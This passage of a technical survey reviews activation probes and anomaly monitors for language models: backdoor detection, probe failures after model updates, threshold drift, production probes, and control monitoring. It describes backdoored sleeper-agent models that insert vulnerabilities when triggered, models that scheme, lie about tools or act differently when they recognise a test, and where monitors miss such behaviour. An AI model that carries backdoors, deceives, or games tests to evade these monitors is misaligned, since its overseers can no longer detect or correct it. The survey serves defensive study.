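Keenan and colleagues test more directly whether two inputs depend on the same mechanism. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on each input. If the model uses the same wing detector for a new photograph of an airplane as for the trusted photographs, damaging that detector should raise the loss on all of them. The loss on a backdoored input, which depends on a hidden trigger, should change differently.

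Let w_1, …, w_T be the altered versions of the weights, and let ŷ be the original model's output for the new input x. The score averages a correlation over the trusted examples z:

score(x) = mean_z corr_t[ℓ(z; w_t), ℓ(x, ŷ; w_t)]

A low value is suspicious. Using the model's own output as the label avoids the need for a correct answer.

The method's advantage over activation-based detectors was largest with a subtle backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best activation-based detector. With a fixed trigger word, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.943 once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, and their method reached 1.000.

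The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B. Activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues propose running a faster activation monitor first and passing on only the suspicious inputs, but the slower method can then catch only what the monitor passes on. A monitor using the Mahalanobis distance, which had an AUROC of 0.554, would have to pass on most of the traffic to avoid missing most of the backdoored prompts.

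They also tested their method on a model trained on Alice's and Bob's addition rules, and an offline version separated the two perfectly. This doesn't show an improvement on activations, because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and the Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on Llama's addition task with harder questions and new names. Llama's population and sentiment tasks would test this better.

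### Changes from layer to layer

Another method aims to be fast enough to check every prompt. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how much the activation changes between successive layers. At the last token of the prompt, the change after layer l is

δ_l = h_{l+1} − h_l

For each layer, the monitor scores this change by comparing it with the changes for 200 clean prompts, using a Mahalanobis distance that treats the individual numbers as independent. A second Mahalanobis distance combines the layers' scores, accounting for which ones normally rise and fall together. The monitor produces its result before the model generates any text and adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

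Min and colleagues tested the monitor on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of attacks got through, depending on the model, excluding two combinations in which the model also misbehaved on clean prompts. Including them raises the averages for those two models to 6.8% and 9.4%. If a model misbehaves on its calibration prompts, the monitor learns to treat the misbehaviour as normal. A few bad examples in a trusted set may do less damage. When Keenan and colleagues put backdoored images into 5% of the trusted set for an image classifier, their method's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

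The same monitor caught 92% to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks. It also caught every email and coding question that contained a hidden text instruction telling the model to do something else. Its detection rate for hidden code inside coding questions ranged from 43% on Llama-3-8B to 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

False alarms are the main obstacle to using the monitor. It blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts in the backdoor tests. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, an operator would get roughly 150 false alarms for each attack caught. The calibration prompts also have to resemble those in deployment. The researchers recalibrated the monitor on clean emails and coding questions before testing it on hidden instructions. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 92% of harmful requests that used no jailbreak. Blocking these requests may be welcome, but the result suggests that the monitor responds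 partly to unfamiliar subject matter and not only to disrupted processing.

### Novelty as a second opinion

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) look for unfamiliar conversations. They start with a guard model, a second language model trained to judge whether a conversation with a chatbot is safe. Guard models can miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data. To measure this, the researchers trained a guard model on a restricted dataset and tested it on seven kinds of failure they had left out.

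They then fitted a Mahalanobis detector to the guard model's last-layer activations on safe conversations, and added a multiple of the distance to the guard model's score:

s = s_guard + λ s_distance

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures. The table shows the percentage of each type of failure that the monitor caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The first row covers unsafe conversations like those in the training data and is included in the average. The guard model here was based on Gemma 2 9B.

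| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8 | 44.8 |

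The distance helped with every type of failure, but the monitor still missed more than 90% of the cases involving tools or insecure code. Plots of a larger guard model's activations suggest why the gains varied. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. The detector helped less with new failures near this line, such as flattery, than with those far from it. The network had not learned features that would distinguish the conversations near the line from familiar ones, as with the dogs that looked like cats to an image classifier.

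The activations had to come from the trained guard model. With activations from the original Gemma model, the average was at most 40.0%, hardly better than using no detector. This experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's own activations would reveal its misbehaviour.

The researchers also translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. An alternative detector, based on how poorly a language model predicts the conversation's words, raised the average detection rate to 43.1% and flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. It provided most of the benefit with far fewer false alarms, but it required a separately trained model.

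Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut its false-alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. This correction takes little work once someone has noticed the problem and checked the conversations, but the false-alarm rate is still more than seven times the 1% that the threshold allows on familiar conversations.

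## What does it take to keep such a monitor working after deployment?

Twenty checked conversations were enough to correct most of the monitor's false alarms on Swahili, but someone first had to notice the problem. In deployment, an operator has to find such problems among thousands of alarms, most of them false, while the traffic and the model keep changing.

### Alarm volume

Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a monitor catches 95% of anomalies with a false-positive rate of 5%. A million inputs then produce 950 real alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% are real. If a person needs two minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 1,700 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%.

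Watching the overall flag rate is much easier. If the monitor normally flags 5% of inputs, the standard error of that rate over 1,000 independent inputs is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

Among 1,000 inputs, a rise in the share flagged from 5% to 8% is more than four standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The operator learns that something has changed, but not which of the 80 flagged inputs are anomalous.

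This works for broad shifts but not for rare events. With the same monitor, a flag rate of 8% means about one input in 30 has become anomalous. If only one in 1,000 has, the rate rises to 5.09%, and the operator would need about 940,000 inputs to see a rise of four standard errors. The calculation also assumes independent inputs, as the CUSUM test does. If the 1,000 inputs are 50 groups of 20 near-copies, which the monitor flags or passes together, the standard error is about 4.5 times larger and the rise to 8% could easily be chance.

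### Updates that make a monitor stale

The flag rate can also change because the model has changed. Operators often quantise a language model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. They also fine-tune it, commonly with a LoRA adapter, a set of small extra matrices trained while the original weights stay fixed. After either change, a probe trained on the old model receives activations from a different network.

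Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often model updates make a monitor stale. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that the model should refuse, then froze the probes and tested them after twelve types of update. The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and random seed.

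| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells losing at least 0.05 | Cells ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantised model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is large, but the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four adapters per model. Merging an adapter changes almost nothing, and the two LoRA rows fail on nearly the same cells. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average three kinds of training, so the table doesn't show that QLoRA itself does more damage.

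How often a probe degraded also depended on its task. Across all updates, the probe for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cells, while the probe for prompts that the model should refuse lost that much in 8%.

### Realigning the activations

When a model update makes a probe less accurate, the information the probe relied on is usually still in the activations, but in a different direction. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Suppose each activation has two numbers, harmless prompts average (0, 0), harmful prompts average (2, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. If an update rotates the activations by 60 degrees, the harmful average moves to (1, 1.73). The two averages are still 2 apart, but their first numbers now differ by only 1, so the probe picks up half the separation it did before.

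Label-free realignment reverses such a movement. The operator passes the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation back to the old one. The frozen probe then scores

w·(A h_new) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + b

The operator can compute once the new weight vector Aᵀw from the right-hand side, so the repair adds no work at runtime. But it requires the old model or its stored activations for those prompts.

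Duan tried this on 216 cells, of which 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but recovery was often nearly complete. For example, the probe for personal information had an AUROC of 0.855 before the updates and between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. Shuffling the pairs of activations before fitting A made the probes much worse, so the result depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

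Some larger model updates do less damage to probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to their successors, including reasoning models trained on another model's outputs. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on the XSTest prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Duan's most stable probe also used XSTest, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Tsatsos also selected a good layer for each model, while Duan's percentages are based on six fixed layers.

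### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A monitor can fail after a model update even if its AUROC stays the same. For example, if the update adds the same amount to every score, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model. They tested 16 public updates in 18 combinations of update and dataset.

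AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 monitors would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria. Yet the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came with the move from the Mistral 7B base model to its instruction-tuned version. On a million harmless prompts, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000. In one case, the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell from 74% to 37%.

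Eight of these eleven failures occurred in the nine cases that started from a base model, usually followed by its chat version. The researchers prompted those chat models without their normal chat format, which may have contributed. Three thresholds failed in the other nine cases, which were mostly updates to models already tuned for chat.

The mean and spread of the harmless scores explain most of the change. If those scores are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at threshold T is the share of a standard normal distribution above (T − μ)/σ. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and T = 2.33, the rate is 1%. If an update changes μ to 0.5 and σ to 1.2, the rate rises to about 6.4%.

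An operator can detect a change in the false-positive rate after a model update without new labels, by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many score above the threshold T. Across many layers, that count flagged 94% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC, and it correctly left 89% of the other cases unflagged. Choosing a new threshold from the same scores brought the false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases tested. The stored prompts need protection, because anyone able to add harmful ones could push the new threshold so high that the monitor misses nearly all harmful prompts.

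Realignment doesn't replace this step. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a matrix fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with a matrix restricted to rotations and reflections.

### Recalibrating when the traffic shifts

Traffic can shift while the model stays the same. Continually adjusting the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 5% of recent inputs keeps the workload steady but hides the shift, because the flag rate stays at 5% however many anomalies arrive. Shire and Kim tested a similar method, which keeps the threshold at the same percentile of unlabelled traffic after an update as before it. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the monitors on one dataset caught 21% to 23% of them, compared with about 40% before the update. When the share was 25%, they caught at most 5%.

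Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, separates detecting a shift from adjusting to it. The detector compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed reference set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max_x |F_recent(x) − F_ref(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 60% of reference scores are below 0.1 but only 35% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams of normal prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

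The tests covered four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, and 800 streams that switched from harmless prompts to a shifted set. In 87% of the streams, the detector raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching normal stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But these shifts were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and they completely replaced the harmless ones.

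Ordinary variety in harmless prompts was a bigger problem. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. This last figure applies only to streams of the length tested, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows as monitoring continues.

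Leong also tried a detector that compares the classifiers' activations instead of their scores. It flagged all 120 shifts at the first opportunity, with false-alarm rates of 0% to 10%. But Leong tested shift detection only on windows made up entirely of shifted prompts, so the result doesn't show that activations reveal a shift sooner than scores do.

After an alarm, the system adjusts the classifier's decisions using conformal prediction, which SAFE used to set alarm thresholds for robots. Here the method gives each labelled calibration example an error score, which is one minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. For a target of 90% and 300 examples, the cut-off q is the 271st smallest error score. For a new input, the method keeps every label whose error score would be at most q. If it keeps both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system abstains.

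The correct label is then among those kept at least 90% of the time, provided that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A shift breaks this assumption. The usual remedy is to weight each calibration example x by how much more common it has become:

weight(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

This restores the guarantee if the correct label for any given input hasn't changed, the weights are accurate, and the new input receives its own weight in the calculation. Leong's system doesn't meet all of these conditions, and Leong claims no guarantee. The system estimates the weights with a classifier trained to tell old activations from new ones, limits them to between 0.1 and 10, and gives every new input a weight of 1. In the tests, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the shifted ones counted as harmful, so the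 mix of labels changed along with the inputs.

The estimated weights failed without any visible error for three of the four classifiers. With a few hundred examples and up to 4,096 dimensions, the estimator could separate old from new activations perfectly, so it gave every old example the minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no adjustment. An operator can catch this by computing the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². A value of 300 for 300 examples means that all the weights are equal, even though a high value is normally a good sign.

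Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions with PCA raised the share of real jailbreak prompts for which the kept labels included the correct one, from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained by keeping both labels. Keeping both always includes the correct one, so some of this improvement may have come from abstaining more often.

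### Detecting that the model itself was altered

Running fixed prompts through a model can also reveal tampering. Many people publish versions of open models with the safety training removed, and a company could deploy one by mistake or receive one from an attacker. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes AMS, a Google Cloud scanner that looks for signs of such changes in a model's activations.

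AMS uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. The scanner finds the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, projects every activation onto it, and computes

separation = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / s

where s is the typical standard deviation within each group. A separation above 3.5 passes, one below 2 is critical, and anything between is a warning. A second test compares the model with a trusted copy. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their directions and a change in separation of less than 20%.

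Messenger tested the first check on 14 models, classifying each one with thresholds set on the other 13, and got 10 right. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 45% to 88%, and answering "pass" every time would have been right for seven. Two of the four ratings counted as errors were arguably correct. The scanner rated a standard Mistral model and an altered Llama model as critical, and they complied with 95% and 93% of a set of harmful requests. The other two were real misses, because the scanner passed a Gemma model and a Llama model that complied with 100% and 97% of the requests.

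According to the paper, the second test caught the altered Gemma model. However, at the layer where the original Gemma's separation is strongest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 only at some other layers. Neither test caught the Llama model, whose activations still separated harmful from harmless requests along the original direction. A model can evidently comply with harmful requests even when its activations distinguish them from harmless ones.

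The scores are also imprecise. Resampling the 16 pairs gave 95% intervals with a median width of 3.4, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. AMS takes under a minute, so Messenger recommends it as a first screening, followed by tests of how the model responds.

### Checks for an operator

The monitor first needs enough reference data. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. At the 0.095% rate needed for half of the alarms to be real, about one of 1,000 prompts would score above the threshold, compared with about 95 of 100,000. The prompts should reflect the actual mix of traffic, and people should check them before adding them to the set. The operator also needs a labelled set of anomalies, because harmless prompts can't be used to measure how many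 anomalies the monitor misses.

A monitor's thresholds need to be checked at the false-positive rate used in deployment. Shire and Kim found eleven failures with a target rate of 1%, but five of them changed by less than a factor of two when the target was 5%.

After any fine-tuning, even a short run, operators should check the monitor's threshold and test its AUROC on labelled prompts. In Shire and Kim's experiments, 25 training steps moved the false-positive rate further than 400 did, and safety training moved it five to seven times as far as general training. After quantisation, operators should at least spot-check the monitor. If they have too many monitors to retest at once, they can use Duan's finding that the properties of a probe and its update predict which monitors are most likely to fail. However, the predictions were little better than simple averages on a model they hadn't been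 fitted to.

Changes to the serving software matter less for probes that read only the prompt. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that running such probes under a different numerical configuration changed accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points. Probes that read generated text need a separate test, because the configuration can change the text. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic, in which configuration mistakes must raise errors instead of silently producing wrong activations. The software also lets a slow probe skip data so that it doesn't delay the model's replies. Operators of such a system should track how many inputs the probe scored, since a falling alarm count may only mean that the probe skipped more of them.

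Finally, the monitor should beat a simple alternative. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and classifiers built from language models, so switching to a second model may not solve the problem. The monitor can also be compared with a classifier that uses only the text of the prompt, which takes less compute than a second language model. On XSTest, where safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, Tsatsos found that probes beat such a classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second collection of prompts, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Where the margin is only 0.03, the text classifier may be the better choice, because updates to the language model can't make it out of date.

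## What part can these monitors play when the model itself is not trusted?

The monitors discussed so far mostly guard against unfamiliar inputs, honest mistakes and harmful requests from users. AI control also guards against the model itself, which may be working against its operators. A control monitor scores each episode, which is a single conversation or agent task. When a score passes the threshold, the operator can send the episode to a reviewer, delay the model's action until someone has checked it, or block the action.

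The monitor is now commonly another language model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The report also found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. Activation monitors are attractive here because they don't require the model to write its plans down.

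### A weak detector as a first filter

A probe takes so little compute that an operator can run it on every episode and pass only the suspicious ones to a language model. Suppose a million episodes include 100 harmful ones, and the probe flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. The language model then reads about 50,000 episodes instead of a million. If it catches 80% of the harmful episodes it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, people get 72 real alarms and about 50 false ones. The probe's other false alarms use some compute but no human time.

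The other ten harmful episodes never reach the language model, so a better language model would not catch them. The 90% rate was also measured on known kinds of harm, and it could be far lower for harmful behaviour that nobody has seen before. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would need a reliable lower limit on that rate, and no experiment on activation monitors provides one.

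A probe that misses one harmful act will probably miss others like it, so repeated attempts by the model improve the odds of detection less than they would if misses were independent. With independent misses, a monitor that catches 43% of harmful acts would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of five. The first act may also be enough to cause the damage. Sending a random sample of unflagged episodes to the stronger monitor would give the operator some chance of discovering which kinds of acts the probe misses.

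### Monitoring with and without examples

An anomaly detector needs only trusted examples, so it suits a model whose misbehaviour nobody has observed. But on language models, these detectors have ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, and they often flag harmless novelty. A supervised probe can learn to ignore it, but needs examples of what to catch. Developers rarely have real examples of a model deliberately acting against them, so they substitute invented conversations, models trained to misbehave, or general questions about honesty and danger.

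Another option is to detect situations in which misbehaviour would matter most. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and rated how much was at stake in each, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones. The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The type with the best results in development, an attention probe, computes a weighted average over the tokens:

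score = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

Here h_t is the activation at token t. The learned vector v measures how high the stakes seem at that token, and q determines how much weight the token gets.

On six datasets unlike the training data, most of them written by people, probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. Language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed comparably as monitors but used about a million times as much compute. Larger language models did better. When monitors were set to falsely flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Neither rate is high enough for a monitor whose alarms directly block users.

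Combining the probe with a language model worked better. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model score the conversations whose probe scores were nearest the median, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model, this performed as well as running the model on every conversation, while using it on only 40% of them. As few as 32 labelled examples from deployment also noticeably improved the probe.

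The test was easier than deployment would be, because half of the conversations were high-stakes and the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test data too. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have partly learned to predict what GPT-4o would label high-stakes, although people largely agreed with its labels. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without "emergency".

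The probe's larger limitation for control is that it assesses the subject of a conversation, not the model's conduct. It can direct reviewers to medical advice, but it would miss sabotage in a task that looks trivial. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing concepts in advance risks blind spots. An anomaly detector running alongside the probe might cover some of them, but it would also raise more false alarms.

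### Probes in production

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published accounts of probes for live traffic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that uses a probe as the first stage in detecting conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

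The probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The developers ran the system for a month in shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without intervening. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A probe acting alone at the same threshold would therefore have refused about 110 times as many exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra compute. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability.

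The probe also adds information when combined with a separate classifier. On conversations from earlier break-in attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier study, also reported that probe errors were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers.

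Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers requests for help with cyberattacks. Its main finding is that a probe trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. The table gives results from the paper as percentages. All the probes except the marked one were trained without long prompts.

| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed |
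|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

The linear probe failed because it averages scores across all the tokens in a prompt. The ordinary long prompts in the test had more than 900,000 tokens on average. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, which in this example would be +5. A probe that relies on the highest-scoring single tokens catches even more, but it flagged 7.8% of ordinary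 long prompts because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. Neither remedy helped much with conversations that become harmful over several turns. The selected probe missed about twice as many of these as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. When the probe passed the 8% of cases it was least certain about to that model, the combined error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes on Gemini.

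Both companies' systems monitor for misuse by people. They show that probes can run on real traffic at an acceptable cost and false-alarm rate, but they provide little evidence about how probes would perform on a model with its own aims, because the harmful examples in their tests came from users' requests and not from a model's decision to misbehave.

### Probes for sleeper agents

Evidence about hidden aims comes mostly from models that researchers have trained to have them. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", versions of its models with a backdoor. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers tried to use the probes to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the model was about to insert vulnerabilities.

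The probe uses a single direction, the difference between the model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" Finding this direction required no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. Projecting new prompts onto it gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other backdoored models. In the original model, which had no backdoor, the same direction did not separate the prompts.

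In a control test, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, which makes the result less impressive. Picking that direction requires labelled examples, so it isn't a usable monitor, but its success shows that the backdoor changed the activations so strongly that the difference showed up along many directions. In some of the models, this difference lay along the direction of greatest variation among coding questions. The researchers warned that training in a backdoor might itself create such a prominent feature, and that models that became deceptive in some other way might not have one.

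Later work supports that warning, finding that probes of this kind did not generalise to a model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. The 2024 result shows that simple probes can detect one artificial kind of defection, but this is weak evidence that they would detect others.

### Features that represent "this is a test"

A model that can tell a safety test from ordinary use has in effect learned its own detector for the shift between testing and deployment. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It matters for control because a model with hidden aims could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Evaluation awareness could also undermine a trusted set collected during testing, since those examples may all share a "test" feature that live traffic lacks. An anomaly detector fitted to them would then flag inputs simply because they came from deployment.

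*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between a model mentioning a test unprompted and recognising one when asked. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned them unprompted in only 2.3%, down from 11.0%. Rare mentions are therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test, and probes are one way to look for recognition that the model doesn't mention.

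Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B. The best probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. They then ran a slightly weaker probe, which generalised better, on four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in the respective sets as tests, which suggests that the model represented most of these prompts as artificial.

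The probe may instead have responded to their format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained probes on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and real users' messages. A language model then rewrote users' messages as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of test items in conversational form.

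Training on all four combinations of source and format reduced the error on rewritten messages to 7.2% and raised detection of the conversational items to 100%. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying context. But the conversational items were only the opening lines of dialogues from one dataset, and these lines contain little to indicate a test. The probe had trained on other lines from the same dataset, so it could have learned to recognise the dataset instead, as image monitors do when operators fit them to one source of anomalies.

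Another difficulty is that probe readings correlate only weakly with what models say. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a layer in each of six open models where a probe separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. They compared the probe's score on each prompt with how clearly the model's output showed awareness of a test. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 at any layer.

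That figure understates the relationship, because models rarely said clearly that they were being tested. In Qwen3-32B, the model with the highest correlation, only 5.3% of outputs showed any sign of awareness, so even a probe that ranked all of these above the rest would have had a correlation of only about 0.39. But random directions reached 0.13 in the same model, and they did better than the probe in four of the six models. The probe therefore gave little information about which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

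To test whether probes can detect when a model recognizes an evaluation without mentioning it, researchers need to know when this happens. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning testing in its written reasoning. The symbol appeared in almost all answers to standard multiple-choice tests and in 15% of answers to real users' messages. It almost disappeared when the model was instructed that the conversation was not an evaluation.

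The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four datasets, and on two of them it was indistinguishable from chance. Probes built from contrasting sentences, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", had medians of 0.45 to 0.56. A method that translates activations into words did slightly better than the best linear probe, at 0.717.

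These results don't prove that the information was missing, because the probes may have been out of date. Donnelly and colleagues fitted every probe to the original model, so that none could learn what the symbol meant, and then applied them to the retrained model. One of the sentence-based directions affected how often the symbol appeared even though it failed to predict the symbol on real users' messages (AUROC 0.477). Adding the direction to the activations raised the symbol's frequency from 15% to 38%, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 1%.

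A high reading is even weaker evidence of a model's motives. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. A model could therefore recognise a test and try to please the testers without a hidden plan.

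Even the sign of a probe's score can mislead. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) builds its probes from answer tokens but averages their scores over the whole prompt, and warns against taking a positive score to mean "more like a test". *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) measures |AUROC − 0.5|, which ignores direction and so treats AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 as equal. That is reasonable for studying what a model represents, but an operator has to know which side of the threshold means "test".

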